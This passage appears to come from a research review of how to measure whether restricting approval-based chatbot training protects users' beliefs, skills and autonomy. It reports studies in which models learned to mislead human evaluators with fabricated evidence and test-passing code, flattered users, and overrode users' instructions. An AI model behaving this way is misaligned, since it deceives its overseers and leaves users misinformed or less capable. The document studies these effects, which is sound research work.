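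For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
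|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. A trial that graded only the text would have found almost no difference, although the people reading it had become much worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. With two options to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. After training, the reading models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

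Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The harm therefore came mainly from what the reward measured, which suggests that restricting the reward signal would help more than limiting training in general.

The models had about seven billion parameters, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It also had no group that answered without a model, so it can't show whether either version left people better off than working alone. The confidence ratings are weaker evidence than the error rates, because the bonus for programming was not a proper scoring rule. At full confidence, it paid $9 for a correct decision and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, it paid $4 and $2. An evaluator who was 60% sure would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty and $3.20 by claiming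 75%. The researchers warn against reading these ratings as probabilities.

Later work supports the direction of the result. The shopping study found that training models on immediate ratings led people to make worse purchases, and *Machine Bullshit* found that models made more false claims after similar training. Neither repeated the experiment, and both come from largely the same group and used small models. A large study of commercial chatbots found more favourable effects on people's answers.

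### Agreeable chatbots on questions with known answers

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a pool of 30. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to the same chatbot with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The two chatbots had the same training and differed only in their instructions.

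Seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. On these, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat, even though 62% of the points it raised across all the tasks supported what the user already thought. The more agreeable version reduced errors by 0.10, or by 0.04 after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. Neither figure differs significantly from the ordinary chatbot's (p = 0.54 and 0.09). Both versions increased people's confidence by similar amounts. Participants found the more agreeable chatbot slightly less useful, so approval and accuracy do not always conflict.

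In a trial of a restriction, the difference in the accuracy of users' beliefs between the restricted and unrestricted chatbots is more relevant than the benefit of either over no chatbot. The unrestricted chatbot could leave people better informed than they would be without one, but less well informed than the restricted chatbot would. A third group without a chatbot would show whether the unrestricted chatbot is harmful or just less helpful.

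Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found a much less reassuring result on a different kind of problem. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people first think of a narrower one, such as even numbers rising by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another example from a chatbot.

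When the chatbot showed random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale in the random group and rose by 5 points with the ordinary chatbot. Results were close to the ordinary chatbot's when the chatbot was told to confirm each guess, with 8.4% of participants finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points.

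Confirming examples can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a user thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely rules, and the chatbot shows 8-10-12. If the chatbot picked examples at random from those that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 might be ten times as likely under the narrower rule, because fewer sets of numbers fit that rule. The odds would then be 10 to 1 in its favour, and 100 to 1 after a second such example. But the chatbot chose the example to match the user's guess, so it is no evidence for the narrower rule. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many rational users who don't know the examples are chosen this way, the probability of choosing each hypothesis stays the same, while individual users become more and more certain of their first guess.

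The study departed from its registered plan by keeping incomplete responses and using a different AI model to mark the answers. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating. Even if a similar share gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%, so drop-out does not explain the gap.

The two studies are compatible. A chatbot helping with a tax bill can tell the user things they don't know, including the answer. In the number game, the user learns only from the examples, so a chatbot that picks examples that agree with the user gives them nothing useful.

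### Feeling certain and feeling taught

Several studies measure changes in people's certainty without checking whether their beliefs are accurate. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Short chats with a model told to agree made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chats with a model told to disagree made them less extreme and less certain. Participants saw the agreeing model as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased.

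*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a third experiment in which some chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated the user or disagreed. One-sided facts mainly drove the changes in how extreme and certain users' views were, and validation drove enjoyment. A restriction that removed compliments but left the selection of facts alone might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without making its users' beliefs more accurate.

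Greater certainty is an error only if the belief is false or the evidence is too weak to support it. In the same experiments, agreeable chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence. Researchers can partly score the accuracy of such ratings by asking everyone in an arm to estimate their percentile among the trial's participants. The true average is 50, because random assignment makes the arms alike. If the estimates average 65, people in that arm overestimate themselves by 15 points on average, although researchers can't tell which individuals are wrong.

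Users' feeling of having learned something is also a poor substitute for measuring the accuracy of their beliefs. In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or ordinary chatbot. According to Lee's Korean-language article on the study, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), people enjoyed the validating chatbot more, but those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot's results were similar to the validating one's.

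An endpoint based on how much people felt they had learned would have favoured the challenging chatbot, but the experiment did not test whether anyone made a better decision. People may write more merely because they have to defend themselves. In the number game, users of the ordinary chatbot grew more confident while nearly all of them failed to find the rule. Felt learning can therefore be at most a secondary endpoint, alongside a test of what people know.

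### How the questions decide the verdict

An agreeable model does most damage to the accuracy of users' beliefs when they start out wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) compared two chatbots designed to behave alike unless the user held a misconception, which one endorsed and the other corrected. Twenty-four students used each chatbot to fix a faulty machine-learning program and took a true-or-false quiz before and after. Their understanding improved less with the agreeable chatbot, especially where they had started with a misconception, but they rated the two equally helpful and 71% noticed no difference.

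A quiz made up only of things the students already knew would have hidden the effect, and one made up only of misconceptions would have exaggerated it. Let w be the share of questions on which users start out wrong. Suppose the restricted model corrects an extra share c of those answers, compared with the unrestricted model, but talks users out of an extra share e of their correct answers. The restricted arm's advantage in correct answers is then

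w·c − (1 − w)·e

With c = 0.30 and e = 0.05, the choice of quiz questions can change which arm scores higher, even when both models stay the same. The restricted arm leads by 12.5 percentage points if users start out wrong on half the questions, but trails by 1.5 points if they start out wrong on a tenth. The arms tie if users start out wrong on about 14% of the questions.

Researchers should sample from the questions users actually ask. They can draw questions at random from usage records collected before the trial, with identifying details removed, and keep those that independent experts can answer. They should fix the list before either model answers any of the questions. Choosing questions on which the two models disagree would inflate the difference between the arms, and choosing famous misconceptions would favour the restricted arm. Researchers can register average accuracy across all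 questions as the endpoint and plan separate results for questions that each participant initially got right or wrong.

Conlon and Schwardmann adopted 30 of the 31 tasks from an earlier study, which limited their freedom to pick tasks that suit a hypothesis. However, problems from economics laboratories are not a sample of what people ask chatbots. Seven tasks with known answers is also a small sample. If the effect of chatting varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1, the choice of seven tasks adds about 0.04 to the uncertainty of the average, however many people take part, compared with 0.01 for 100 tasks.

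### Disputes and personal advice

Many conversations concern questions that have no agreed correct answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy proposals, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with versions of GPT-5.4-mini that had different instructions. In a separate factual test, the version told to put accuracy first kept 81.9% of its answers correct under repeated pressure, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with both versions (36% and 38% of discussions), but their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. They were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version.

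We cannot tell whether those falls in confidence were improvements without knowing how much confidence the evidence warranted. The accuracy-first version also moved opinions towards rejecting the proposals, but all three proposals called for a new policy, and the direction might have reversed if the statements had opposed one. Similarly, persuasion experiments measure how far opinions move, not whether they become more accurate. Beliefs about AI consciousness changed in the steering experiment by Kirk and colleagues, but nobody knows which of those beliefs are correct.

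Researchers can still score the factual parts of a dispute. People who disagree about a four-day week can estimate what happened to output at firms that tried one. They can also estimate how many others share their view, which researchers can check with a survey. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants what share of the others had made the same choice as them, or had exceeded a set amount, and paid a bonus for accurate estimates.

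Disagreement itself contains information when two people dispute a fact that nobody has yet settled. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities they give to the same claim, and m the average of the two. The sum of their Brier scores is

(p₁ − o)² + (p₂ − o)² = 2(m − o)² + (p₁ − p₂)²/2

If a chatbot pushes two users' probabilities for a claim further apart without changing their average, their total squared error rises whether or not the claim is true. For example, suppose one user gives the claim a probability of 60% and the other 40%, and after separate chats they give it 90% and 10%. Their total squared error rises from 0.52 to 0.82. Researchers could therefore register the gap between people with opposite initial views as an endpoint for unresolved factual questions.

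The ordinary chatbot in the 30-task study narrowed such gaps by 0.22 standard deviations, and the more agreeable one did not change them significantly. But many of those tasks involved personal preferences, such as how much money to give a stranger. Two people with different values can both be right about what they want to give, so bringing their answers closer together does not make them more accurate.

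Researchers studying personal advice sometimes treat other people's judgement as the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Agreement among readers is useful evidence, but they have heard only one side of the story. A trial can also ask for predictions that can be checked later, such as the chance that a friend will reply to an apology within a week, and score them when the week ends.

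## Reliance on the system and change in users' skills

A user can leave a conversation with accurate beliefs and still be unable to answer the next question alone. Researchers call this inability "reliance", but they also use the word for how much people use a system, how often they agree with its advice, and how much they feel they need it. A restriction on training could lower one of these and raise another, so preregistering "reliance" as the endpoint leaves unclear which one the experiment will measure.

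### Use, agreement, felt dependence and inability

Amount of use is the easiest of the four to record but the hardest to interpret. Suppose people ask a chatbot ten questions a day and spend two minutes on each, for a total of 20 minutes. If the model becomes useful for more things, they may ask 15 questions and spend 30 minutes a day. If it instead ends every reply with a tempting offer to continue, they may also reach 30 minutes by spending three minutes on each of the same ten questions. A model that settled each question in one minute would cut the total to ten minutes and might serve them best.

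The same difficulty arises with companion chatbots. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that no level of intensity marks the point where turning to an AI for comfort becomes a problem. They call it overreliance when the habit becomes compulsive, displaces contact with other people or weakens the user's autonomy. Of 114 conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour linked to overreliance, but only 10.5% showed observable harm. The harm figure may be too low, because transcripts can miss harm that occurs outside the app.

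The 63.2% also depends on how long people chat. About 9.8% of users' messages contained such a behaviour. If these messages were scattered at random, a conversation with ten user messages would have a 64% chance of containing at least one, and one with 20 an 87% chance. An arm with longer chats would look worse on this measure even if its users' messages were no more worrying. Counting behaviours per message avoids this problem.

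Researchers need a questionnaire to measure how dependent users feel. Fang and colleagues used one scale for emotional dependence, including distress at separation and a sense of needing the chatbot. They used another for compulsive use with harmful consequences. After a week of use, participants averaged only 1.45 on the dependence scale, which runs from 1 to 5, so a restriction would have little room to lower the average. The researchers also treated these week-one scores as a baseline and adjusted for them, which removes any difference between groups that arose during the first week. Participants can't report dependence on a chatbot they have never used, but researchers can ask about their dependence on chatbots in general before they start using it.

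People who say they rely on a system do not necessarily follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), felt reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often participants followed the AI's recommendation, so it explained about 18% of the variation. Sadness at parting from a chatbot, such as the separation distress that Kirk and colleagues measured, also does not show that someone has lost a skill.

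### When following advice is appropriate

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. They separate this from the person's ability to tell when to follow it. A trial needs to measure both, because users can follow or reject advice whether it is right or wrong.

Take 100 tasks with two options each, on which the chatbot's advice is right 80 times. The numbers below are illustrative.

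| Advice | User's decision | Usual name | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Appropriate reliance | 76 | 68 |
| Right | Rejects | Under-reliance | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong | Follows | Over-reliance | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Appropriate self-reliance | 4 | 14 |
| **Agreement with advice** | | | **92%** | **74%** |
| **Correct final answers** | | | **80%** | **82%** |

Users in arm A agree with the chatbot far more often but get slightly fewer answers right. They answer 80% correctly, the same score they would have got by accepting all of the chatbot's answers. Low agreement is no better than high agreement as an endpoint, because people who rejected advice at random would also agree less.

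Accuracy has its own weakness, because it depends on how good the advice is. Arm A follows 95% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, while arm B follows 85% and 30%. If these rates stay the same and the advice is right with probability a, the shares of correct answers are

arm A: 0.95·a + 0.20·(1 − a)

arm B: 0.85·a + 0.70·(1 − a)

The arms tie when the advice is right 83% of the time (a = 0.83). At 95%, arm A scores 91% and the other arm 84%, although arm A's users still accept four out of five errors. Researchers can therefore favour the trusting arm by choosing tasks the chatbot usually gets right, or the sceptical arm by choosing tasks it often gets wrong. Reporting the follow rates for right and wrong advice separately prevents this, and weighting them by how often the chatbot is right in ordinary use gives a fair overall score.

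In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which is not a significant difference. Explanations made people follow advice somewhat more often, whether or not it was right, which raises the score whenever most of the advice is right.

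Even the full table cannot show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Of the 80 tasks where the advice is right, one person might already know the answer to 70 and switch to the chatbot's answer on six of the other ten. Another might know only 40 and switch on 36 of the other 40. Both end up with 76 right answers, but the first corrected 60% of their mistakes and the second 90%. To tell them apart, researchers ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used such a procedure. It measures how often people abandon a wrong answer for right advice (relative AI reliance) and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice (relative self-reliance). But answering first may itself make people think harder, so a trial could find less over-reliance than the same models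 cause in normal use.

Conversations with a chatbot seldom have one moment at which the user accepts or rejects a recommendation. As Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a user may adopt an argument but not its conclusion, or keep three sentences of a draft and rewrite the rest. They suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final version, whether people check sources, and how they respond to planted errors. They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, counting it as over-reliance when the user relies on the model and doesn't get the desired result. This would misclassify someone who sensibly followed good advice and was unlucky, but averaging over many decisions reduces the problem.

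### Asking a chatbot, a friend or an expert

Reliance can also change whom people ask for advice. When the trial of abstaining from AI blocked assistants, some participants turned to relatives or colleagues. *Tailored to you* had participants rate, before and after five days of AI conversations about relationships, how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or a subject expert for advice. By the end they were most comfortable with the chatbot. Comfort with human advisers had fallen in the group with a plain model and in the group whose model remembered earlier chats, but not in the group whose model drew on an intake survey. That group ended up more comfortable asking experts than the plain-model group was (d = 0.29). All three groups had daily access to AI, so this trial cannot show how much of the decline AI use caused.

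The trial also tested over-reliance directly. Participants listed plausible uses for a household item, believing that part of their bonus depended on it, and the AI gave them some impossible suggestions. Personalisation had no detectable effect on how many of these they accepted. The group using the model with memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions (d = 0.17, p = 0.027), but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. Scoring both kinds of suggestion lets researchers distinguish gullibility from sensible use of help.

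Participants also reported each day how ready they were to take the AI's advice. After the first session, both personalised groups were less ready than the plain-model group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The remembering model had nothing to remember yet, and the researchers note that the wording of the personalisation instructions may explain the gap. The trial varied instructions and background information, not training, but the result shows how easily a difference in wording can be mistaken for the effect under study.

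### A test with the system removed

Usage records can show that people complete more tasks with a chatbot, but not whether they are learning to do those tasks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock–formation gap: records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, while controlled studies can detect new skills forming, but only on a small scale.

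A skill endpoint for a trial of a restriction has four steps.

1. Everyone takes a test without AI before the trial.
2. Each arm uses its assigned model for a fixed period.
3. Both arms take the same new test without AI as soon as the period ends.
4. They take another after a delay of a week or more.

The trial compares unaided scores between arms, adjusting for scores before the trial. It uses the delayed test to measure lasting effects, because scores on an immediate test can reflect temporary ones, such as annoyance at losing the chatbot or facts still fresh in memory.

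Participants may secretly use AI in the unaided test. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin describe two pilots in which 35% and then about 25% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, the second time despite explicit warnings. They switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. If one model leaves people more inclined to use AI, participants in its arm will probably cheat more and score better as a result, so supervision matters most when the models do differ in this way.

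### Four experiments on learning with AI

The following experiments varied whether people had access to AI, and one also varied the AI's instructions, but none compared differently trained versions of a model.

Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks. Without AI, they then took a quiz on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17%, though it is 15% of the available points. With 26 people per group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

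The AI group was not significantly faster. But four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and we don't know how long they would have needed, so the comparison may understate how much time the assistant saved. Among those with AI, the four who delegated all the coding averaged 19.5 minutes and 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 22 minutes and 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more interested in learning.

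Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger experiments with 1,222 people. Participants practised fraction problems or reading questions for about ten minutes, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave the model each problem and its solution in advance. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

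| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / control | d | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first result is weaker than it looks. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. The rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. If both groups had the same share of people who were weak at fractions, the AI group kept about 44 weak participants whose counterparts were dropped from the control group. These people alone would explain the whole gap if they solved almost none of the final problems, which is quite possible. The second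 experiment, which gives the best estimate of the three, fixed this with a pretest before anyone had AI, and the effect fell by more than half.

In that experiment, people who said they used the AI mainly for direct answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who used it for hints solved 76%. Participants who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither of these two groups had help, so the difference between them must come largely from who chose not to use the AI. Similar self-selection could explain part of the gap between hints and answers. The hint group's score is therefore weak evidence that hints are harmless, even though it is close to the control group's.

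Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence. That may be partly right, but people also skip problems they know they cannot solve, so skipping depends on skill too. The researchers tested participants immediately after removing the AI, and they acknowledge that they cannot say whether the effects last even a few hours.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest comparison between aided and unaided work, a trial in which nearly a thousand high-school mathematics pupils had either no AI, a standard GPT-4 chatbot or a GPT-4 tutor with instructions designed to protect learning. The tutor used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. During practice, pupils with the standard chatbot scored 48% higher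 than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, which pupils took without AI, the standard-chatbot group scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it, and the tutor group scored about the same as those pupils.

Practice scores therefore made both forms of AI look like large improvements, yet neither group did better in the exam. Pupils who used the tutor did, however, score higher than those who used the other chatbot in both practice and the exam. A trial of a restriction also compares two versions of an AI, so researchers cannot assume that aided and unaided tests will disagree about which version is better. Researchers who relied on the aided test here would still have badly misjudged how much pupils learned.

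AI access can also improve unaided performance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Only 68% of the students with access used AI. If access had no effect on those who didn't use it, the immediate gain among users was about 0.4 standard deviations. More students with AI access than without it broke the rules on the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

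The overall quality of the two groups' essays barely differed while students had AI, but when everyone wrote without it a week later, the AI group's essays were clearer, better written and more relevant. Students who had mostly asked AI to explain things tended to improve, while those who had mostly asked it to write lost their earlier advantage.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because AI's effect on a skill seems to depend on whether it replaces practice of that skill or frees time for it. In the fraction experiments, the AI could do what the test later measured. In the essay experiment, it could take over some of the writing, but the test asked about the topic, and students spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. Training on users' approval could lead a model to do either, since people may approve of a quick answer when they are in a hurry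 and a clear explanation when they are curious.

A trial of a restriction would probably find smaller differences than these, because both arms have AI. If the difference were 0.10 standard deviations, half that in the second fraction experiment, the trial would need about 1,570 people per arm without a baseline test.

### Does unaided skill matter if people keep the AI?

Few people worry that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic. If workers will always have a chatbot, a test without one measures performance in a situation they will rarely face. Suppose users of an unrestricted model score 90 with their chatbot and 55 without it, while users of a restricted model score 80 and 65. An aided test favours the unrestricted arm by ten points and an unaided test favours the restricted arm by the same amount. If people have the chatbot for a share s of their future tasks, their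 average scores are

unrestricted: 90·s + 55·(1 − s)

restricted: 80·s + 65·(1 − s)

The arms tie at s = 0.5. At s = 0.8 the unrestricted arm leads by 83 to 77, so the objection is valid, though limited, for a task that people nearly always do with AI.

Shen and Tamkin reply that people need skill to supervise the AI as well as to work without it. They consider the ability to find errors crucial for noticing when AI-written code is wrong, and the gap between their groups was largest on questions that tested this ability, although that breakdown was exploratory. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a calculator is highly reliable and affects one narrow skill, while chatbots make mistakes and can affect many connected abilities, including the judgement people need to notice those mistakes. Liu and colleagues argue that children need to learn fractions in order to learn algebra, even if a machine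 can do the sums.

If an AI is right 90% of the time and the user corrects 60% of its errors, the finished work is right 96% of the time. If a less skilled user corrects only 30%, it is right 93% of the time. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the figures become 99.6% and 99.3%. The gap is a tenth as large, but the less skilled user still misses seven errors per thousand tasks, compared with four for the more skilled user. That difference hardly matters for party invitations, but it is serious for drug doses. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to spot as systems improve, which would widen the gap if skilled users kept more of their ability to find them than less skilled users did. Users' own skill matters less where another AI system can do some of the checking well.

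The answer also depends on the level of skill. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), an economic model of education, considers a case where basic competence keeps its value because people need it to use and oversee AI, and advanced expertise continues to earn a premium, but AI replaces the skills in between. This is an assumption, not a finding, but it suggests that a test without AI should focus on the skills users need to check AI output rather than on everything they could once do by hand.

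Researchers can directly measure how well people check the AI's work by giving them samples with a known number of planted errors. They should count both the errors people catch and the correct work they wrongly reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Participants in both arms should check identical material, because users of a more accurate model would otherwise have fewer errors to find.

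When each arm takes an aided test with its own model, the score mixes what users have learned with what the model can do. To separate these, researchers can randomly give half of each arm the other arm's model for the final test. If people who spent the trial with the restricted model score higher whichever model they use in the test, the difference lies in the users. A restricted model that was merely less helpful could also produce this result by leaving people to do more of the work themselves, so researchers should record how long people worked and how much they finished during the trial.

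## User autonomy

A user who knows the facts and works well without help may still end a friendship because a chatbot kept calling the friend toxic. Whether that choice was the user's own depends on what autonomy means. Researchers and philosophers use the word to mean feeling in control, having and using real options, or holding aims one would still endorse after learning what had influenced them. These meanings require different measures, and a restricted model could do better on one and worse on another.

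### Felt control, real options and informed endorsement

Felt control can be worth measuring because only users know how a conversation felt, and pressure is unpleasant even when it leads to a sound decision. But users may report full control after a chatbot has quietly manipulated them, and may report pressure when it has only disagreed with them openly. If the restriction makes a model more willing to disagree, felt control will therefore tend to be higher in the unrestricted arm.

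Real options matter even when people feel free. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit who has enough food to live on but can decide only such things as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. Researchers can count some of a user's options, for instance by asking which alternatives the user considered and whom else they could have consulted. But more options are not always better. A chatbot that lists ten careers adds little if nine are unsuitable, and someone who joins a monastery chooses to give up most of their options.

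Informed endorsement separates manipulation from good advice. On an account close to that of the philosopher John Christman, a desire is someone's own if they would not reject it after learning how they came to have it. Someone who learns that a chatbot changed their mind by hiding half the evidence has a reason to change it back, while someone persuaded by a sound argument usually does not. This test is hard to apply because users seldom know what influenced them, explaining the influence can itself sway them, and a thoroughly changed person may approve of whatever changed them.

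Sharma and colleagues use a definition close to informed endorsement, with accuracy added. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Losing a skill therefore matters only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on what they care about. A sailor with GPS, for example, is not disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself, so a trial that only counted how often users took the chatbot's advice would not measure autonomy in this sense.

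### Asking users, before and after they know more

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how much control people feel they have. The Sense of Agency Scale (Tapal et al., 2017) includes a statement about being in full control of what one does, but several of its items concern bodily movement, which a chatbot is unlikely to affect. The psychological needs scale by Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) is more relevant because it includes items on whether one's decisions reflect what one really wants. Both scales cover life in general, so changing one chatbot would probably shift the scores very little. Researchers can reword the items to refer to the chatbot, but the answers may then resemble a satisfaction rating.

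Researchers can test informed endorsement by letting people make a real decision after a chat, telling them how the chatbot may have influenced it, and seeing whether they stand by the decision. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, some shoppers similarly reversed a decision by returning their purchases, but they did so after learning about the product rather than about the chatbot's influence.

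Some people would change their minds even without the disclosure, so half of each arm should read a neutral text instead. Suppose 20% of people in the unrestricted arm reverse their decision after the disclosure and 12% after the neutral text, compared with 14% and 11% in the restricted arm. The disclosure then accounts for 8 percentage points of reversals in the unrestricted arm and 3 in the restricted arm, a difference of 5 points. Because the estimate compares four groups, the trial would need about 3,000 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

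The disclosure is harder to word, because researchers can truthfully tell only one arm that its model learned to win users' approval, and this warning might make people reject good advice. A more even-handed test would replace the disclosure with the other arm's model's answer to the participant's question, and the neutral text with a second answer from the participant's own model.

### Who made the final choice

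Usage logs can show who took an action, but that is weak evidence of who decided on it. Yang (2026, *When History Overrides Intent*) studied assistants that let a profile of the user built from earlier conversations override the user's current request. In an experiment with 360 people, some participants received a letter that suspended an arrangement, although the instruction had been to cancel it. Three-quarters of them sent the letter, including 11 people who still said their final intention was to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched the instruction.

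A log would record the final choice as the user's in all these cases. Yang distinguishes completing a task from "faithful enactment", meaning that the action carries out the user's current instruction. A trial could measure this by recording what participants intend before they see a draft and asking again after they send it, since people may change their minds for good reasons.

The experiment varied how the assistant behaved, not how developers trained it, but it suggests a risk for both arms. A model that learns to please users may act on their passing impulses, while one that learns to resist may hold them to preferences they no longer have.

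### Rating the conversation

Transcripts are easy to collect, and AI models can rate them in bulk. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model rate 249,834 Claude conversations on who drove the work. The human led in 72% of them, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18%. The AI most often worked this way in tasks such as making presentations and converting documents, which people can hand over with little loss of autonomy. Someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot for verdicts on their marriage could be rated as leading the conversation throughout, even though they are relying on the chatbot's judgement.

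The ratings also need better validation before a trial could rely on them. Shao and colleagues refined the instructions for each rating until the model agreed with human labels on all ten sample conversations, so that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations. Even if the model also matched the human labels on ten new conversations, its true accuracy could still be about 70%.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) rated chatbots on how well they support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through action. It tested 25 models on 3,000 queries from simulated users, covering six behaviours.

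| Behaviour | Simulated situation | Reply that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request lacks crucial information | Asks for the missing information |
| Avoid value manipulation | A user puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | Accepts the value and works with it |
| Correct misinformation | A dense paragraph contains one false claim | Corrects it unprompted |
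| Defer important decisions | A stressed user wants the model to make a major life decision | Hands the decision back |
| Encourage learning | A student wants guidance without the answer | Guides with questions |
| Maintain social boundaries | A user proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declines and explains the model's limits |

A second model grades each reply, starting at ten points and deducting for faults. In one example, a student asked for help with a statistics problem but didn't want a direct explanation. A model that explained it anyway drew 18 points of deductions. Because scores stop at zero, it received the same score as a reply with ten points of deductions.

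Support for agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the worst on avoiding value manipulation, so an average over the six behaviours can hide a poor result on the one that matters most for a particular restriction. A model should also go along with a user's strange values but resist their false beliefs, and training on approval might improve the first behaviour and damage the second. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise. They point out, for example, that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question.

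Sharma and colleagues studied real users by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if its features could lead someone to distorted beliefs, borrowed value judgements or actions that don't fit their values. Anthropic estimates that the potential was severe in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

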